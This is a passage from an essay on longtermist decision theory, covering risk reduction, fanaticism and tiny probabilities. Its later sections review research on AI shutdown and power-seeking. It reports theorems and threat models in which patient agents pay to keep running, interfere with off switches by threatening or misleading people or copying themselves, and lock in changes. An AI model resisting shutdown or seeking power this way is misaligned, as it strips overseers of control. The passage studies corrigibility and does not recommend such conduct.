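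In the break-even rule, b is here the suffering that each later century would contain. Happiness doesn't offset this suffering, so a longer future strengthens the case for ending that future. Even a painful method would be justified if it caused less suffering than all later centuries combined.

Knutsson (2019), in *The world destruction argument*, replies that traditional utilitarianism faces a similar objection, because it implies that someone should kill everyone and replace them with other beings if this would increase total wellbeing. When the future is long, the successors need to be only slightly happier than we are. Suppose the killing eliminates a century of everyone's wellbeing and the successors are as numerous as we are. They then need to be only slightly more than 0.01% happier for total wellbeing over 10,000 centuries to increase.

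The two cases differ in practice because replacement requires someone who can create better successors, while destruction requires only a weapon. This affects how often each view would recommend killing everyone, but it doesn't help someone who rejects negative utilitarianism because it could ever do so. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson has since granted that many standard objections apply equally to both views, and has proposed new ones meant to apply only to the negative view. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to Gustafsson's “Against Negative Utilitarianism”* argues that classical utilitarianism faces corresponding objections that are worse.

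## How long effects last and how likely they are

In the previous section, the present generation's "costly act" was guaranteed to make humanity last 1,000 centuries instead of ten. Real acts have no such guarantee, so their value depends on how long their effects last and how likely they are to work. A treaty may prevent a war this century and lapse in the next, and an attempt to change the distant future may achieve nothing.

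### One safer century

Suppose every century that humanity survives is worth v, and each century, including this one, carries an extinction risk of h. Humanity gets through i centuries with probability (1−h)ⁱ, so survival acts as a discount factor of 1−h per century. The expected value of the future is

v(1−h) + v(1−h)² + v(1−h)³ + … = v(1−h)/h.

Now suppose we can remove a fraction f of this century's risk but can't affect later risks. This raises the chance of surviving the century by fh. If humanity survives, it gains this century's v and the expected value of everything after it, which together come to v + v(1−h)/h, or v/h. The act is therefore worth

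fh × v/h = fv.

The risk h cancels out. A more dangerous world has more risk to remove this century, but it also has less future to save, because later centuries are just as dangerous.

With a risk of h = 0.2 per century, the future is worth 4v, and abolishing this century's risk adds only v. Permanently cutting the risk to 0.1% per century makes the future worth 999v. The permanent cut leaves this century slightly less safe than abolishing its risk would, so its extra value comes entirely from the lower risk in later centuries.

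In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad uses this result from a model by Ord to question the common combination of beliefs that the risk of extinction is very high and that reducing it is astronomically valuable. Ord, for example, puts the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six. If later centuries are no safer, the future is probably short, and there is less to gain by protecting it.

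This greatly weakens the case for strong longtermism. On Greaves and MacAskill's restricted estimate, $100 spent on preventing catastrophe from AI saves 100 lives, 4,000 times as many as the same amount spent on bednets. With ten billion lives per century and a constant risk of 20%, it saves 0.05 lives, which is still twice as many as bednets save.

Even under a constant hazard, a society should give up a great deal for a safer century. If v is the value of one century of everyone's wellbeing, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth 0.1v, or ten years of that wellbeing. But protection that lasts only this century is worth at most v, however long humanity might last, and removing all risk for N centuries adds only Nv.

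Thorstad also tries assumptions that are kinder to the astronomical view. The table gives the value of removing a tenth of the risk.

| Assumption | h = 20% | h = 2% | h = 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| This century only | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| Every century | 0.56v | 5.6v | 56v |
| This century only; century i is worth i × v | 0.5v | 5v | 50v |
| This century only; century i is worth i² × v | 4.5v | 495v | 49,950v |
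| This century only; century i is worth i³ × v | 60.5v | 73,505v | 75 million v |

Cubic growth would fit a civilisation that settles space in every direction at a fixed speed. Thorstad doubts that this expansion will start soon enough to matter, and notes that demographers expect the human population to shrink. With any of these changes, reducing risk is worth less as h rises, so pessimism about the risk still weakens the case for paying to reduce it.

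### The time of perils

Ord and other pessimists reply that humanity is living through an unusual period, a "time of perils" in the astronomer Carl Sagan's phrase. They think new technology has made us powerful enough to destroy ourselves, but that the risk will fall to a very low level if we survive the next few centuries. Temporary protection could then have a permanent effect, because the survivors would reach a state that lasts without further help from us.

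Suppose the perilous period lasts N centuries with risk h in each, and the risk afterwards is h′. The safe future is worth V = v(1−h′)/h′ from the moment it begins. Removing a fraction f of this century's risk is now worth

fv(1 − (1−h)ᴺ) + fh(1−h)ᴺ⁻¹V.

The part before the plus sign is the gain within the perilous period, which never exceeds fv. The rest is the extra chance of reaching safety, multiplied by what safety is worth. For h = 20% and f = 0.1, the total comes to:

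| Later risk per century | N = 2 | N = 10 | N = 20 | N = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.4v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 2.8v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 26.9v | 3.0v | 0.1v |

The reply works only if the danger passes quickly and the later risk is tiny. Thorstad compares someone who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend with someone who faces the same daily chance for a year. The first person should spend heavily on safety, but the second will almost certainly die whatever they do and should try to enjoy the time they have.

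One reason to expect such a sharp fall in risk is that humanity may grow wiser, as Sagan and Ord hope. Ord compares humanity to a young person who has yet to acquire virtues such as patience and unity. Thorstad finds too little detail in this account to support a fall of the required size. Several countries already contain at least 5% of the world's population, so uniting them with everyone else would multiply the number of people whose safety each of their governments cares about by at most twenty, but cutting risk from 20% to 0.01% requires a 2,000-fold reduction.

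Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2020 that as people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and survival matters more, so a society that allocates its resources well moves workers and research into safety. In his model, the risk may rise for a while but eventually falls towards zero. Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments available, but points out that consumption drives the risk in the model, whereas pessimists mostly fear new technology. Safety research can also be dangerous, since a system that deflects asteroids away from Earth could also send them towards it. Countries may also underinvest in safety because most of the benefit goes to other countries.

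Settling other planets would protect humanity against asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord estimates the total natural risk at only about one in 10,000 per century. An engineered pandemic or a hostile AI system might well reach a colony on Mars. Colonies many light years apart would be safer, but they probably won't exist for millennia, and the argument fails if the perilous period lasts that long.

Thorstad leaves aside Bostrom's suggestion that advanced AI could end the danger, for instance by putting a single entity in control of civilisation to manage every risk. Handing over control would be the kind of drastic one-time intervention that long horizons favour. If it cut the risk from 20% to 0.01% for good, it would be worth almost 10,000 centuries of everyone's wellbeing, and an optimiser that believed this would accept nearly any present harm to bring it about.

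Even weak arguments for a time of perils may be enough to justify placing a high value on reducing risk now. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* objects that Thorstad's conclusion requires near certainty that the risk will never fall to almost zero, which is hard to justify. Suppose there is a 99% chance that the risk stays at 20% forever and a 1% chance that it drops to one in a million after this century. Eliminating this century's risk is then worth about 2,000v, nearly all of it from the unlikely case. To keep the value below 2v, we would have to put the chance of such a drop below one in 200,000. I think this objection succeeds against any confident use of the constant-hazard result, but it also makes the case for large sacrifices depend on a scenario we may consider very improbable.

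### Effects that wear off

In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney models how the expected benefit of an act fades with time. Suppose we can give $1 million either to public health in poor countries, which yields about 10,000 years of healthy life, or to pandemic research, which slightly raises the chance that an intelligent civilisation exists a thousand years from now. After that date, events outside our control may cancel the difference the research made. A later catastrophe may destroy the civilisation it saved. Or, if humanity has died out, another intelligent species may evolve or arrive from elsewhere and take humanity's place.

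If such events happen at a constant rate r per year, the chance that none has happened after t years is e^(−rt), which works like a discount factor. The research has an expected value of

p × ∫ V(t)e^(−rt) dt,

where p is the increase in the chance of survival and V(t) is the value of civilisation per year at time t. In one version of the model humanity stays on Earth and V is constant, so for a sufficiently long future the expected value is about pV/r. In the other, humanity spreads through space and V eventually grows with the cube of time. Where the facts are uncertain, Tarsney chooses assumptions that count against the research.

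According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the paper, the research does more good than public health if r is below about 0.000135 per year with space settlement, or below 0.000000012 without it. These rates correspond to one cancelling event every 7,400 years and one every 83 million years, respectively.

The second figure shows how small a lasting gain can be and still match a large immediate one. At break-even, pV is 0.000000012 of the public health benefit, or about one hour of healthy life a year shared among all of humanity. If that hour is gained every year for an average of 83 million years, the total equals 10,000 years of healthy life now.

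An estimated extinction risk of one in six per century, if constant, is a yearly rate of about 0.0018. That is far too high for the research to be the better option, with or without space settlement. The risk would have to fall below about 1.3% per century with space settlement, or about one in 800,000 per century without it.

Nobody knows r, and averaging over the possibilities favours the research. Suppose r is almost certainly one in a thousand per year but has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being one in a hundred million. The expected duration of the benefit is then about 101,000 years, of which the unlikely case contributes 100,000. Tarsney finds the same pattern in the full model, where longtermism looks robust once we include uncertainty, but on some plausible views of the world its advantage depends heavily on minuscule probabilities of astronomical payoffs.

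### Lock-in

Like extinction, a society's institutions and values might last, and Tarsney describes how they might become very hard to change. A society may have several stable arrangements but only a limited time to move between them, after which leaving the current one becomes very unlikely. A constitution can protect an arrangement against hostile governments, and long-lived religions suggest that values can persist when traditions and institutions support them.

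A lasting change makes a lasting difference only if it wouldn't have happened anyway. Suppose opponents reverse a reform at a rate of 1% a year, and that without us others would have introduced it at a rate of 4% a year. The difference we make fades at the sum of the two rates, 5% a year, so it lasts about 20 years on average instead of the 100 years that reversal alone would imply. Making the reform impossible to reverse extends this only to 25 years.

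Entrenching the reform is worth much more if nobody else would ever introduce it. Lowering the yearly rate of reversal from 1% to 0.01% extends the gain from 100 years to 10,000 and raises the break-even cost by the same factor. An optimiser that sums over time therefore has a strong reason to make its changes hard to undo. If it has misjudged which arrangement is better, the mistake lasts as long as the gain would have.

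There is little evidence that people can choose such changes well. Philip Tetlock found that the accuracy of experts' political forecasts declined towards chance within about five years, although Tarsney notes that it stayed above chance. Tarsney knows of no dataset of forecasts that look more than a century ahead. People can easily make unimportant differences that last a million years, for example by burying a corrosion-resistant object deep underground.

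Persson and Savulescu (2024), in *On the prospects of longtermism*, accept that values could become locked in, but doubt that the locked-in values will include concern for the distant future as long as people remain partial to themselves and those close to them. They also argue that harming is easier than benefiting, so the accidental effects of people's actions are more likely to be bad than good. If they are right, we can't assume that unforeseen long-term effects cancel out.

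### Tiny chances of enormous gains

In these models, a very small probability can dominate the result because expected value multiplies each outcome's value by its probability, and the value has no upper limit. Eliezer Yudkowsky called this problem "Pascal's mugging". A stranger asks for your money and promises an enormous benefit in return. Suppose you put the chance that the promise is true at one in a quadrillion. If the benefit is worth more than a quadrillion times your money, paying has the higher expected value, and if you hesitate, the stranger can promise more.

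One reply is that larger promises deserve less belief. The economist Robin Hanson, quoted in the encyclopedia article *Pascal's mugging*, mentions assigning a low prior probability to states of the world in which many people get hurt. If the probability falls at least as fast as the stakes rise, the mugger gains nothing by promising more. *Contra Thorstad* rejects this general strategy because it requires extreme confidence that very large outcomes won't happen.

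*Fundamental physics, existential risks and human futures* (2025), which discusses the risks of physics experiments, argues that before we act on the product of a small probability and a large impact, we should be confident of a lower bound on the probability and an upper bound on the impact. We should also look for other hypotheses with similar or higher products. This is good advice in cases like Pascal's mugging, because there is probably an equally unlikely story in which keeping the money is the better choice. But after this search, someone who maximises expected value still acts on the largest product, however small its probability.

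Fanaticism is the view that any tiny chance of a large enough gain is better than a guaranteed modest gain. Hayden Wilkinson's *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2020) illustrates it with a choice between two ways of giving away $2,000. One is certain to save a person from malaria. The other funds research that might, in the distant future, allow infinitely many blissful minds to run on an exotic form of matter called positronium. The research has the higher expected value even if its chance of success is only one in 10¹⁰⁰. This is also true if the number of minds is finite but large enough.

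### Arguments for fanaticism

Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine that you are dying and hold a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket for ten years that works with probability 0.999. You accept, and he keeps offering trades, each of which multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. After 50,000 trades you hold a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years that has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and you die that night.

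Anyone who objects to the final ticket must either reject one of the trades or deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, A must be better than C. Under a "reckless" theory, which is close to what Wilkinson calls fanatical, every trade is an improvement. Under a "timid" theory, there is some point at which no increase in the prize, however large, makes up for a slight fall in its probability.

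Wilkinson also argues that denying that a tiny chance of a large enough prize beats a certain gain leads to one of two absurd results. Suppose a tiny chance of a prize is never better than saving v lives for certain, however large the prize. If the gamble can be better than a smaller certain gain, the ranking depends on scale, because multiplying every outcome by the same number can reverse it. If the gamble is never better than a certain gain, however small, there must be two almost identical probabilities such that an astronomical prize at the lower one is no better than a trivial prize at the higher one.

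Uncertainty about events that nobody can change can also favour long shots. Suppose you are very uncertain how much value the history of ancient Egypt contained, and your uncertainty follows a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with such heavy tails that it has no mean. Adding one life for certain shifts this curve slightly to the right. Adding a one-in-a-million chance of an enormous prize instead moves a little probability from everywhere on the curve to its far right. If the curve is wide enough, with a scale of at least a million lives in this example, the gamble gives a higher chance than the certain life of exceeding any given total up to the size of the prize. With a large enough prize, this can be true of every total.

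Even someone who rejects fanaticism should then prefer the gamble, if they accept that a higher chance of reaching every level of value is better. But if historians could discover exactly what happened, the same person would prefer the certain life, whatever the historians found. The person knows in advance which choice they would make with more information, yet they can't make it now. Wilkinson considers this worse than accepting fanaticism. The argument depends on heavy-tailed uncertainty, so someone whose uncertainty has thinner tails can avoid this particular case.

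Fanaticism also leads to conflicting preferences. A St Petersburg gamble pays 2 units of value with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8 and so on, so its expected value is infinite even though every payout is finite. If an expected-value maximiser compares two independent gambles of this kind, they are equally good at the start, but whatever the first one pays, the maximiser would then prefer the unplayed second gamble to that payout. Beckstead and Thomas show that a similar conflict arises for every reckless theory, including those that don't use expected value.

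They also show that, under weak assumptions, a reckless agent prefers any chance of an infinite gain to a guaranteed finite gain of any size. Evidence about the size of the chance would not change this preference unless it showed that the chance was zero.

### Bounding value

If value has an upper limit, a small enough probability can never justify giving up a substantial certain gain. Suppose saving x lives is worth x/(x + 1,000), so total value never reaches 1. This rule favours a 1% chance of saving 1,000 lives over saving one life for certain. But if both numbers are 1,000 times larger, it favours saving 1,000 lives for certain over a 1% chance of saving a million.

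Wilkinson objects to this dependence on scale, but many people would choose the same way. In *On the Offense against Fanaticism*, a reply in the January 2025 issue of *Ethics*, Bottomley and Williamson (2024) defend attitudes to risk that depend on the stakes.

A harder problem is that the limit applies to everything of value, including the past. If 100 million equally valuable lives have already been saved, the same rule prefers the 1% chance of saving a million more. The right choice now depends on what happened in ancient Egypt. Beckstead and Thomas add the case of a utopia whose records describe an equally good past. Total value there is close to the limit, so benefiting everyone adds almost nothing. It may be better to help a few people only if an unlikely conspiracy theory about a terrible past is true. Bounded value thus leads to long shots of its own. (A later section treats bounded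 utility as a design choice for AI agents.)

### Aversion to risk

Ordinary risk aversion doesn't prevent fanaticism. An agent whose utility is the logarithm of the number of lives saved is averse to risk, but its utility has no upper limit, so it will give up a certain gain for any chance, however small, of a large enough prize.

The philosopher Lara Buchak's theory separates attitudes to risk from the value of outcomes by transforming probabilities so that bad outcomes get extra weight. An agent that squares the probability of doing better than the worst outcome, for instance, treats a one-in-a-million chance as one in a trillion. As Beckstead and Thomas point out, a prize a million times larger makes up for this, so the theory stays reckless unless utility has a limit.

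Giving extra weight to bad outcomes can also favour drastic acts, because it can make extinction look better than survival. Suppose survival has a 70% chance of leading to a good future worth 100 and a 30% chance of leading to a terrible one worth −100, for an expected value of 40. An agent that follows Buchak's approach and squares the probability of the good future values survival at −100 + 0.49 × 200 = −2, below the 0 it gives to extinction. Richard Pettigrew has argued that longtermists who accept risk aversion may have to favour hastening extinction instead of preventing it.

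### Ignoring tiny probabilities

In 1714 the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed treating very small probabilities as zero. Bradley Monton, a recent defender of this idea, argues that each of us lives only once and makes too few choices for long shots to succeed. Wilkinson replies that many people make moral choices, so a policy of taking long shots could succeed across all their choices combined. But if 100 billion people each took a thousand gambles with a one in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of success, the chance that even one succeeded would be about one in 10⁸⁶. Wilkinson therefore relies on a universe with vastly more decision-makers, and notes that there may be infinitely many.

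Another defence is that real agents can't calculate probabilities exactly, so any sensible rule must let them ignore probabilities close enough to zero. Wilkinson answers that a rule for ignoring probabilities below some threshold would need its own margin of error, and so would the rule with that margin. Repeating this step would eventually let agents ignore everything.

The simple version of the proposal also depends on how we describe the outcomes. A 50% chance of ten more years of happy life seems well worth having. But if we list every slightly different way those years could go, the probability of each may fall below the threshold, and ignoring them all would make the offer worthless. Beckstead and Thomas fix this by ignoring the extreme ends of the range of outcomes, except to break ties. Even then, a chance just below the threshold of creating 10⁸⁰ lives is no better than a chance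 just above it of creating one life.

The threshold also creates a problem for collective action. Suppose a billion dollars would lower the risk of catastrophe by one in 100,000, and ten million people each give $100. Each donation lowers the risk by about one in a trillion. With a threshold of one in a billion, every donor should ignore the effect of their own gift, but a government that spent the whole sum should take its effect into account. Petra Kosonen has defended ignoring tiny probabilities but denies that doing so undermines longtermism, and rejects the argument that people can disregard the far future because their individual chance of making a difference is small.

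## Staying in operation and keeping options open

An agent that adds up its own future reward can gain by keeping itself running, as well as by changing something in the world. If someone switches it off, it loses all its later reward, so b in the break-even rule is its whole reward per step rather than a small improvement. At γ = 0.999, the plant refit in the first section was worth almost ten days of earnings, but an agent that collects those earnings as reward should be willing to give up as much as 999 days of them to avoid shutdown.

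An agent loses less from being shut down if its objective counts outcomes in the world, whoever brings them about. It loses only the difference between what it would have achieved and what happens without it, which is nothing if an equally good successor takes over.

Bostrom and others argue that agents with very different goals are likely to pursue survival and resources, because these help with so many goals. This idea is called instrumental convergence. The computer scientist Stuart Russell summarises it as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Researchers have since proved several theorems about when the idea holds for optimal policies.

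### Power as average optimal value

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, treat power as the ability to achieve many different goals. They define the power of a state as

(1−γ)/γ × average of (optimal value − present reward),

where the average runs over many possible reward functions, and the optimal value is the highest discounted total the agent can collect from that state. Subtracting the present reward leaves out something the agent can no longer influence. The factor (1−γ)/γ keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1.

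Their main example is a small graph. An agent stands at a junction where it can go left, go right or shut down, and it can never return to the junction. On each side, an entrance leads to a room with two states. In the right-hand room the agent can stay in either state for ever. In the left-hand room it can stay in one state but not in the other. Shutdown is a single state with no exit, so the agent receives that state's reward at every later step.

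Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. After shutdown the agent stays in one state, whose reward averages 1/2. On the right it can settle in the better of two states, whose reward averages 2/3. The next table gives the power each choice leads to at γ = 1 and how often each choice is best.

| Choice | Power at γ = 1 | Best at γ = 0 | Best for average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
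| Shut down | 0.50 | 33% | 24% |
| Left | 0.58 | 33% | 29% |
| Right | 0.67 | 33% | 47% |

At γ = 0 the agent considers only the next state. Each choice leads to one state with a random reward, so none has an advantage. An agent that maximises average reward considers only where it can settle, and the right-hand room offers the most choice.

The advantage of right over left doesn't depend on these particular random rewards. Turner and colleagues prove, for every discount factor, that if we take any set of rewards and try every way of assigning them to the states, at least as many assignments favour right as left. To see why, take any assignment that favours left and swap the rewards of the two sides, state by state. The agent can now do on the right everything it could do on the left before, so right is better. Every assignment that favours left therefore has a partner that favours right.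 Swapping an assignment that favours right doesn't always produce one that favours left, because on the right the agent can also stay in the state that it would have to keep leaving on the left.

### Paying to get in

The swap doesn't settle whether the agent should shut down, because shutdown takes effect at once, while reaching a room requires passing through an entrance. Suppose both entrances have a reward of −50, one state in the right-hand room has a reward of 1, and all other states, including shutdown, have a reward of 0. Going right means losing 50 once and then gaining 1 per step, so the agent does better going right if its effective horizon exceeds 51 steps and shutting down if its horizon is shorter.

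When future rewards are not discounted (γ = 1), Turner and colleagues rank policies by average reward, so rewards collected before the agent settles into its final state or cycle no longer affect the ranking. They prove that, for most reward functions, the best policy then avoids ending up in any given state where the agent could stay for good, such as shutdown. In the video game Pac-Man, running into a ghost leads to a single final screen, while survival leaves thousands of possible endings open. Most reward functions therefore favour survival, even though few resemble the game's score.

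The paper proves less for γ just below 1. Power changes continuously with γ, so a choice that leads to strictly more power at γ = 1 also does so at every γ close enough to 1. The paper leaves the corresponding question about optimal actions to later work. Blackwell's result answers it for any one finite problem without ties, but only for γ above a threshold, which rises with the reward an agent must give up to reach the states that are better in the long run. We therefore can't infer from the result for γ = 1 how patient an agent must be before it resists shutdown.

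Patience also makes irreversible choices matter more than reversible ones. If an agent can move between two states in one step in either direction, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the power of the two states differs by at most 1−γ. At γ = 0.99, such a move changes the agent's power by at most 0.01. This limit doesn't apply to choices the agent can't undo.

Gaining power can also mean taking a longer route. In another of their graphs, going north keeps three final states within reach, while going north-east keeps only two of those three. Going north leads to more power (3/4 against 2/3), but with random rewards going north-east is optimal two times out of three, because it is the direct route to two of the final states and the best one is usually among them.

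### Agents that don't choose optimally

Turner and Tadepalli's *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* extends the argument beyond optimal policies. They call a decision procedure retargetable if changing its parameters, such as the rewards, can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. Suppose a game of Pac-Man can end with death, a cherry or an apple, and these have utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order. Two of the six possible orders give death the highest utility, and the other four give it to a fruit.

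In general, if there are n distinct ways to turn any parameter setting that leads to outcome set A into one that leads to set B, then at least n times as many settings lead to B as to A. This result applies to some learning procedures, including one that tries actions at random and then keeps the action that earned the most reward. It doesn't apply to a procedure that does the same thing whatever its parameters.

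Greedy and far-sighted agents can make opposite choices because they choose among different sets of outcomes. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, the player's first move can be up, down, left, right or jump. Suppose every move except down leads to death. A greedy agent picks the move with the highest immediate reward, which is fatal in four out of five ways of assigning rewards to the moves. An agent that cares about its final state has many more states to choose from if it survives, so most reward functions lead it to go down.

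### Thornley's three theorems

*The Shutdown Problem* (Thornley, 2024) starts from conditions that a useful agent seems likely to meet, rather than from a count of goals. The shutdown problem is to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently.

The first theorem applies when the agent gives up nothing by interfering with the button. It assumes that the agent thinks at least one step ahead, prefers higher chances of better outcomes and is indifferent to interference as such, along with three more technical conditions. An agent that meets these conditions will try to stop the button being pressed whenever it prefers to stay on, and will try to get it pressed whenever it prefers to be off.

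The second theorem suggests that useful agents often have such preferences. Suppose an agent searches for facts and prefers more facts to fewer, both among short runs and among long runs. If each run yields between 0 and 5 facts, there are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one. An agent with complete and transitive preferences can be indifferent about at most six of these pairs. In each of the others, at least 30, it prefers either the short run or the long one, which gives it a reason to interfere with the button.

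The third theorem concerns agents that have to pay for interference. It applies to an agent that meets five conditions:

1. Its preference between two options doesn't depend on which other options are available.
2. It is indifferent between two runs with the same utility at every step and the same time of shutdown.
3. For any two options, it prefers one or is indifferent (completeness).
4. Its preferences are transitive.
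5. It is patient. Starting from some run, it would give up e units of utility at an early step to gain ke units at a later step. It would also turn down an extra e units early if they cost it le units later.

A shorter run is identical to the starting run until someone presses the button just before the later step. If the agent prefers the starting run to the shorter one, it likes a version of the starting run with e less early and ke more later better still. By transitivity, it prefers that version to the shorter run, so it is willing to give up e early to stay on. If the agent prefers the shorter run, it also prefers that run to a version of the starting run with e more early and le less later, so it is willing to give up e early to be off. If it is indifferent, both conclusions follow.

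In Thornley's example, utility is the number of facts the agent discovers. A reasonably useful agent should prefer discovering 101 facts at step 2 over 50 facts at step 1. Suppose it is also indifferent between being shut down immediately and being shut down after a step in which it finds no facts. Then it prefers finding no facts at step 1 and 101 at step 2 over finding 50 at step 1 and then being shut down. It will therefore use all the resources it would have spent finding those 50 facts to prevent the shutdown instead.

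An agent that discounts needs only a γ above 50/101, or about 0.495, to have this preference. The next table shows the largest number of facts such an agent would give up now to stay on.

| γ | To find 101 facts at the next step only | To find 101 facts at every later step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50 | 101 |
| 0.9 | 90 | 909 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 9,999 |
| 0.999 | 100 | 100,899 |

Patience therefore makes an agent more useful and also raises the price it will pay to control its off switch. Thornley expects an agent that maximises only the next step's utility to look to us as if it were "flailing wildly". Training agents to be impatient could still help, but only if designers can ensure that interference always costs more than the agents will pay. (An agent with no preference between runs of different lengths violates completeness; a later section covers attempts to train such agents.)

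Designers could also train an agent to dislike interfering with its shutdown button. Thornley doubts that they could tell whether this dislike covers every method of interference, since an agent could mislead or threaten people, build a decoy button or copy itself elsewhere. They also couldn't tell whether the dislike is strong enough. If the agent earns 1 per step and treats interference as a one-time loss of 1,000, it will interfere once its effective horizon exceeds 1,001 steps. A penalty of more than 1 for every step it runs after a request to stop would work at any horizon, because each of those steps would lose more than it earns.

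### When someone asks the agent to stop

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) objects that Thornley's first theorem describes an agent that nobody has asked to stop. Such an agent might still stop when asked, just as a dog may want to eat what it finds on a walk and still drop it on command. A request to shut down is evidence that carrying on could end badly, so an agent may conclude that it will do more good by stopping. The first theorem also requires the agent to be indifferent between obeying and disobeying, which an agent that cares about human wishes won't be. Thorstad argues that the theorem leads to a catastrophe only if we also assume that the agent is badly confused about human preferences or largely unconcerned with them, even after an emphatic warning.

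This is a good objection to the first theorem, but it is weaker against the third, which doesn't require indifference to interference. If the agent concludes from the request that stopping is better, the third theorem implies only that the agent will give something up to be off. Thorstad doesn't regard that as a fault when the alternative is a catastrophe.

If the agent still sees some value in carrying on, its patience affects how it responds to the warning. Suppose it earns 1 per step, and the request persuades it that carrying on has a 10% chance of causing an immediate loss of 1,000. The expected loss of 100 is enough to stop it at γ = 0.99, where carrying on is otherwise worth 99, but not at γ = 0.999, where it is worth 999. If the warning is instead about lasting harm, with a 10% chance that every later step will be worth −10 rather than 1, the expected reward per step is −0.1, so the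 agent should stop at any γ. Both cases assume that the agent's objective counts the harm.

### What a count of goals can show

Thorstad argues in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024) that the results of Turner and colleagues don't support the conclusion people usually want to draw from them, that AI systems are likely to take power from humanity. Turner and colleagues define gaining power as becoming better placed to achieve one's goals, whatever those are, so an agent that wants to save whales gains power by becoming better at saving whales. They partly agree with Thorstad. They only conjecture that patient optimal agents tend to gather resources at the expense of others, and they say their results don't prove that superintelligent agents will seek power.

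Thorstad also shows that the count of states is easy to change, by replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the symmetry argument implies that most reward functions favour going there. Either agents would go, in which case designers have an easy way to make them harmless, or agents would treat all of Dreamland as much the same as shutdown, in which case the number of states on each side is not a good guide to their behaviour.

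The second answer seems right for any agent that understands its situation. An agent that values all the states of Dreamland equally gains nothing from having more of them. The number of states is informative only when rewards can vary independently from state to state, as they do in the graph with random rewards.

A further objection is that what most goals favour doesn't show what a particular agent will do. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) points out that an agent acts on the values it has, not on rearrangements of them. Someone who helps an old lady across the street could instead have robbed, blackmailed or murdered her. If that person's values were reassigned among these four acts, three quarters of the possible assignments would favour a crime. This doesn't make a crime likely, because people don't acquire their values at random. Thorstad argues that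 even imperfect training could reliably teach an agent that shutting itself down is better than disempowering humanity.

Thorstad adds that the philosopher Dmitri Gallow has found very few convergent aims that follow without substantial assumptions about designers: preserving one's options, preserving one's current goals and leaving less to chance. Disempowering humanity might not even preserve the agent's options, since it would leave the agent with fewer others to interact with.

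One reply is that understanding human values isn't the same as acting on them. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, accepts that an intelligent system may know what people want, but argues that it will still do whatever scores highest on its own objective. Thorstad grants that moral motivation is a separate question from moral understanding, but says that anyone who expects catastrophe has to show that the motivation will be missing, which the counting theorems don't do.

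### Goals that training leaves open

Training narrows the goals an agent might have, but may leave many possible. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, assume that a trained agent learns some goal under which its behaviour in training was optimal, and that all such goals are equally likely. In the video game CoinRun, for example, agents learned to reach a coin that was always at the end of the level. Both getting the coin and reaching the end were goals that fitted this training. When researchers moved the coin, the agents ignored it and ran to the end.

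Suppose the agent reaches a new situation in which it can either shut down or carry on, and carrying on leads only to states it never visited in training. For any goal that makes shutdown optimal, we can swap the reward of the shutdown state with that of a state the agent can keep returning to. The new goal fits the training equally well, because training covered neither state. It also makes carrying on better than shutting down, since in this model the agent collects the shutdown reward only once but can collect the other reward repeatedly. If n states allow such a swap, at least n/(n+1) of the goals that fit the training lead the agent to avoid shutdown, or 90% if n is nine.

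Patience affects n because a state allows the swap only if its expected discounted number of visits is above 1. A state where the agent can stay once it arrives qualifies if the agent can reach it within 22 steps at γ = 0.9, or within 459 steps at γ = 0.99. At γ = 0.5, only states one step away qualify.

The weakest assumption is that all the remaining goals are equally likely, and Krakovna and Kramar list it among their simplifications. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad considers it implausible for current systems because they learn general features of situations and apply them to new cases. A system that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino snake just because it never encountered one in training. With nine possible swaps, the agent has a 90% chance of avoiding shutdown if all the goals are equally likely, but only about an 8% chance if training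 makes each goal that accepts shutdown 99 times as likely as each of its swapped versions.

A trained system also may not pursue anything like a reward function. Turner and Tadepalli note that many methods use reward only to adjust the network during training, which doesn't guarantee that the network will try to maximise reward outside training. Their theorem would apply to such a system only if its training procedure is retargetable in the required way.

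Turner also describes how training could produce resistance to shutdown without goals being drawn at random. If staying alive and gaining resources helped an agent complete its tasks in training, the agent may come to value them for their own sake. This depends on the tasks. An agent that often got more reward by prolonging its run would have learned that doing so helps, but training could not reward this in an agent that never had the chance.

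## Deadlines, final periods and compounding bets

Shortening an agent's horizon gives it less reason to make sacrifices for lasting gains or to resist shutdown, but does not prevent all extreme policies. By the same break-even rule, an agent with a short horizon will accept a permanent loss in return for a small one-time gain. At its last step, it will accept any later loss, however large, in return for any immediate gain.

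### Emptying the lake

Suppose a lake holds at most 100 tonnes of fish. Each year a company catches as much as it likes, and the remaining stock grows by 25% before the next year. If the lake starts full, the company can catch 20 tonnes a year for ever, because the other 80 grow back to 100.

Now suppose the company makes a ten-year plan that counts only the catch. The best plan takes 20 tonnes in each of the first nine years and all 100 in the tenth, for a total of 280 instead of 200. A longer plan only postpones this. The best thousand-year plan also empties the lake in its last year, which adds 80 tonnes to a total of 20,000.

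With a discount factor and no last year, emptying the lake brings in an extra 80 tonnes now and loses 20 in every later year. The company should empty it immediately if

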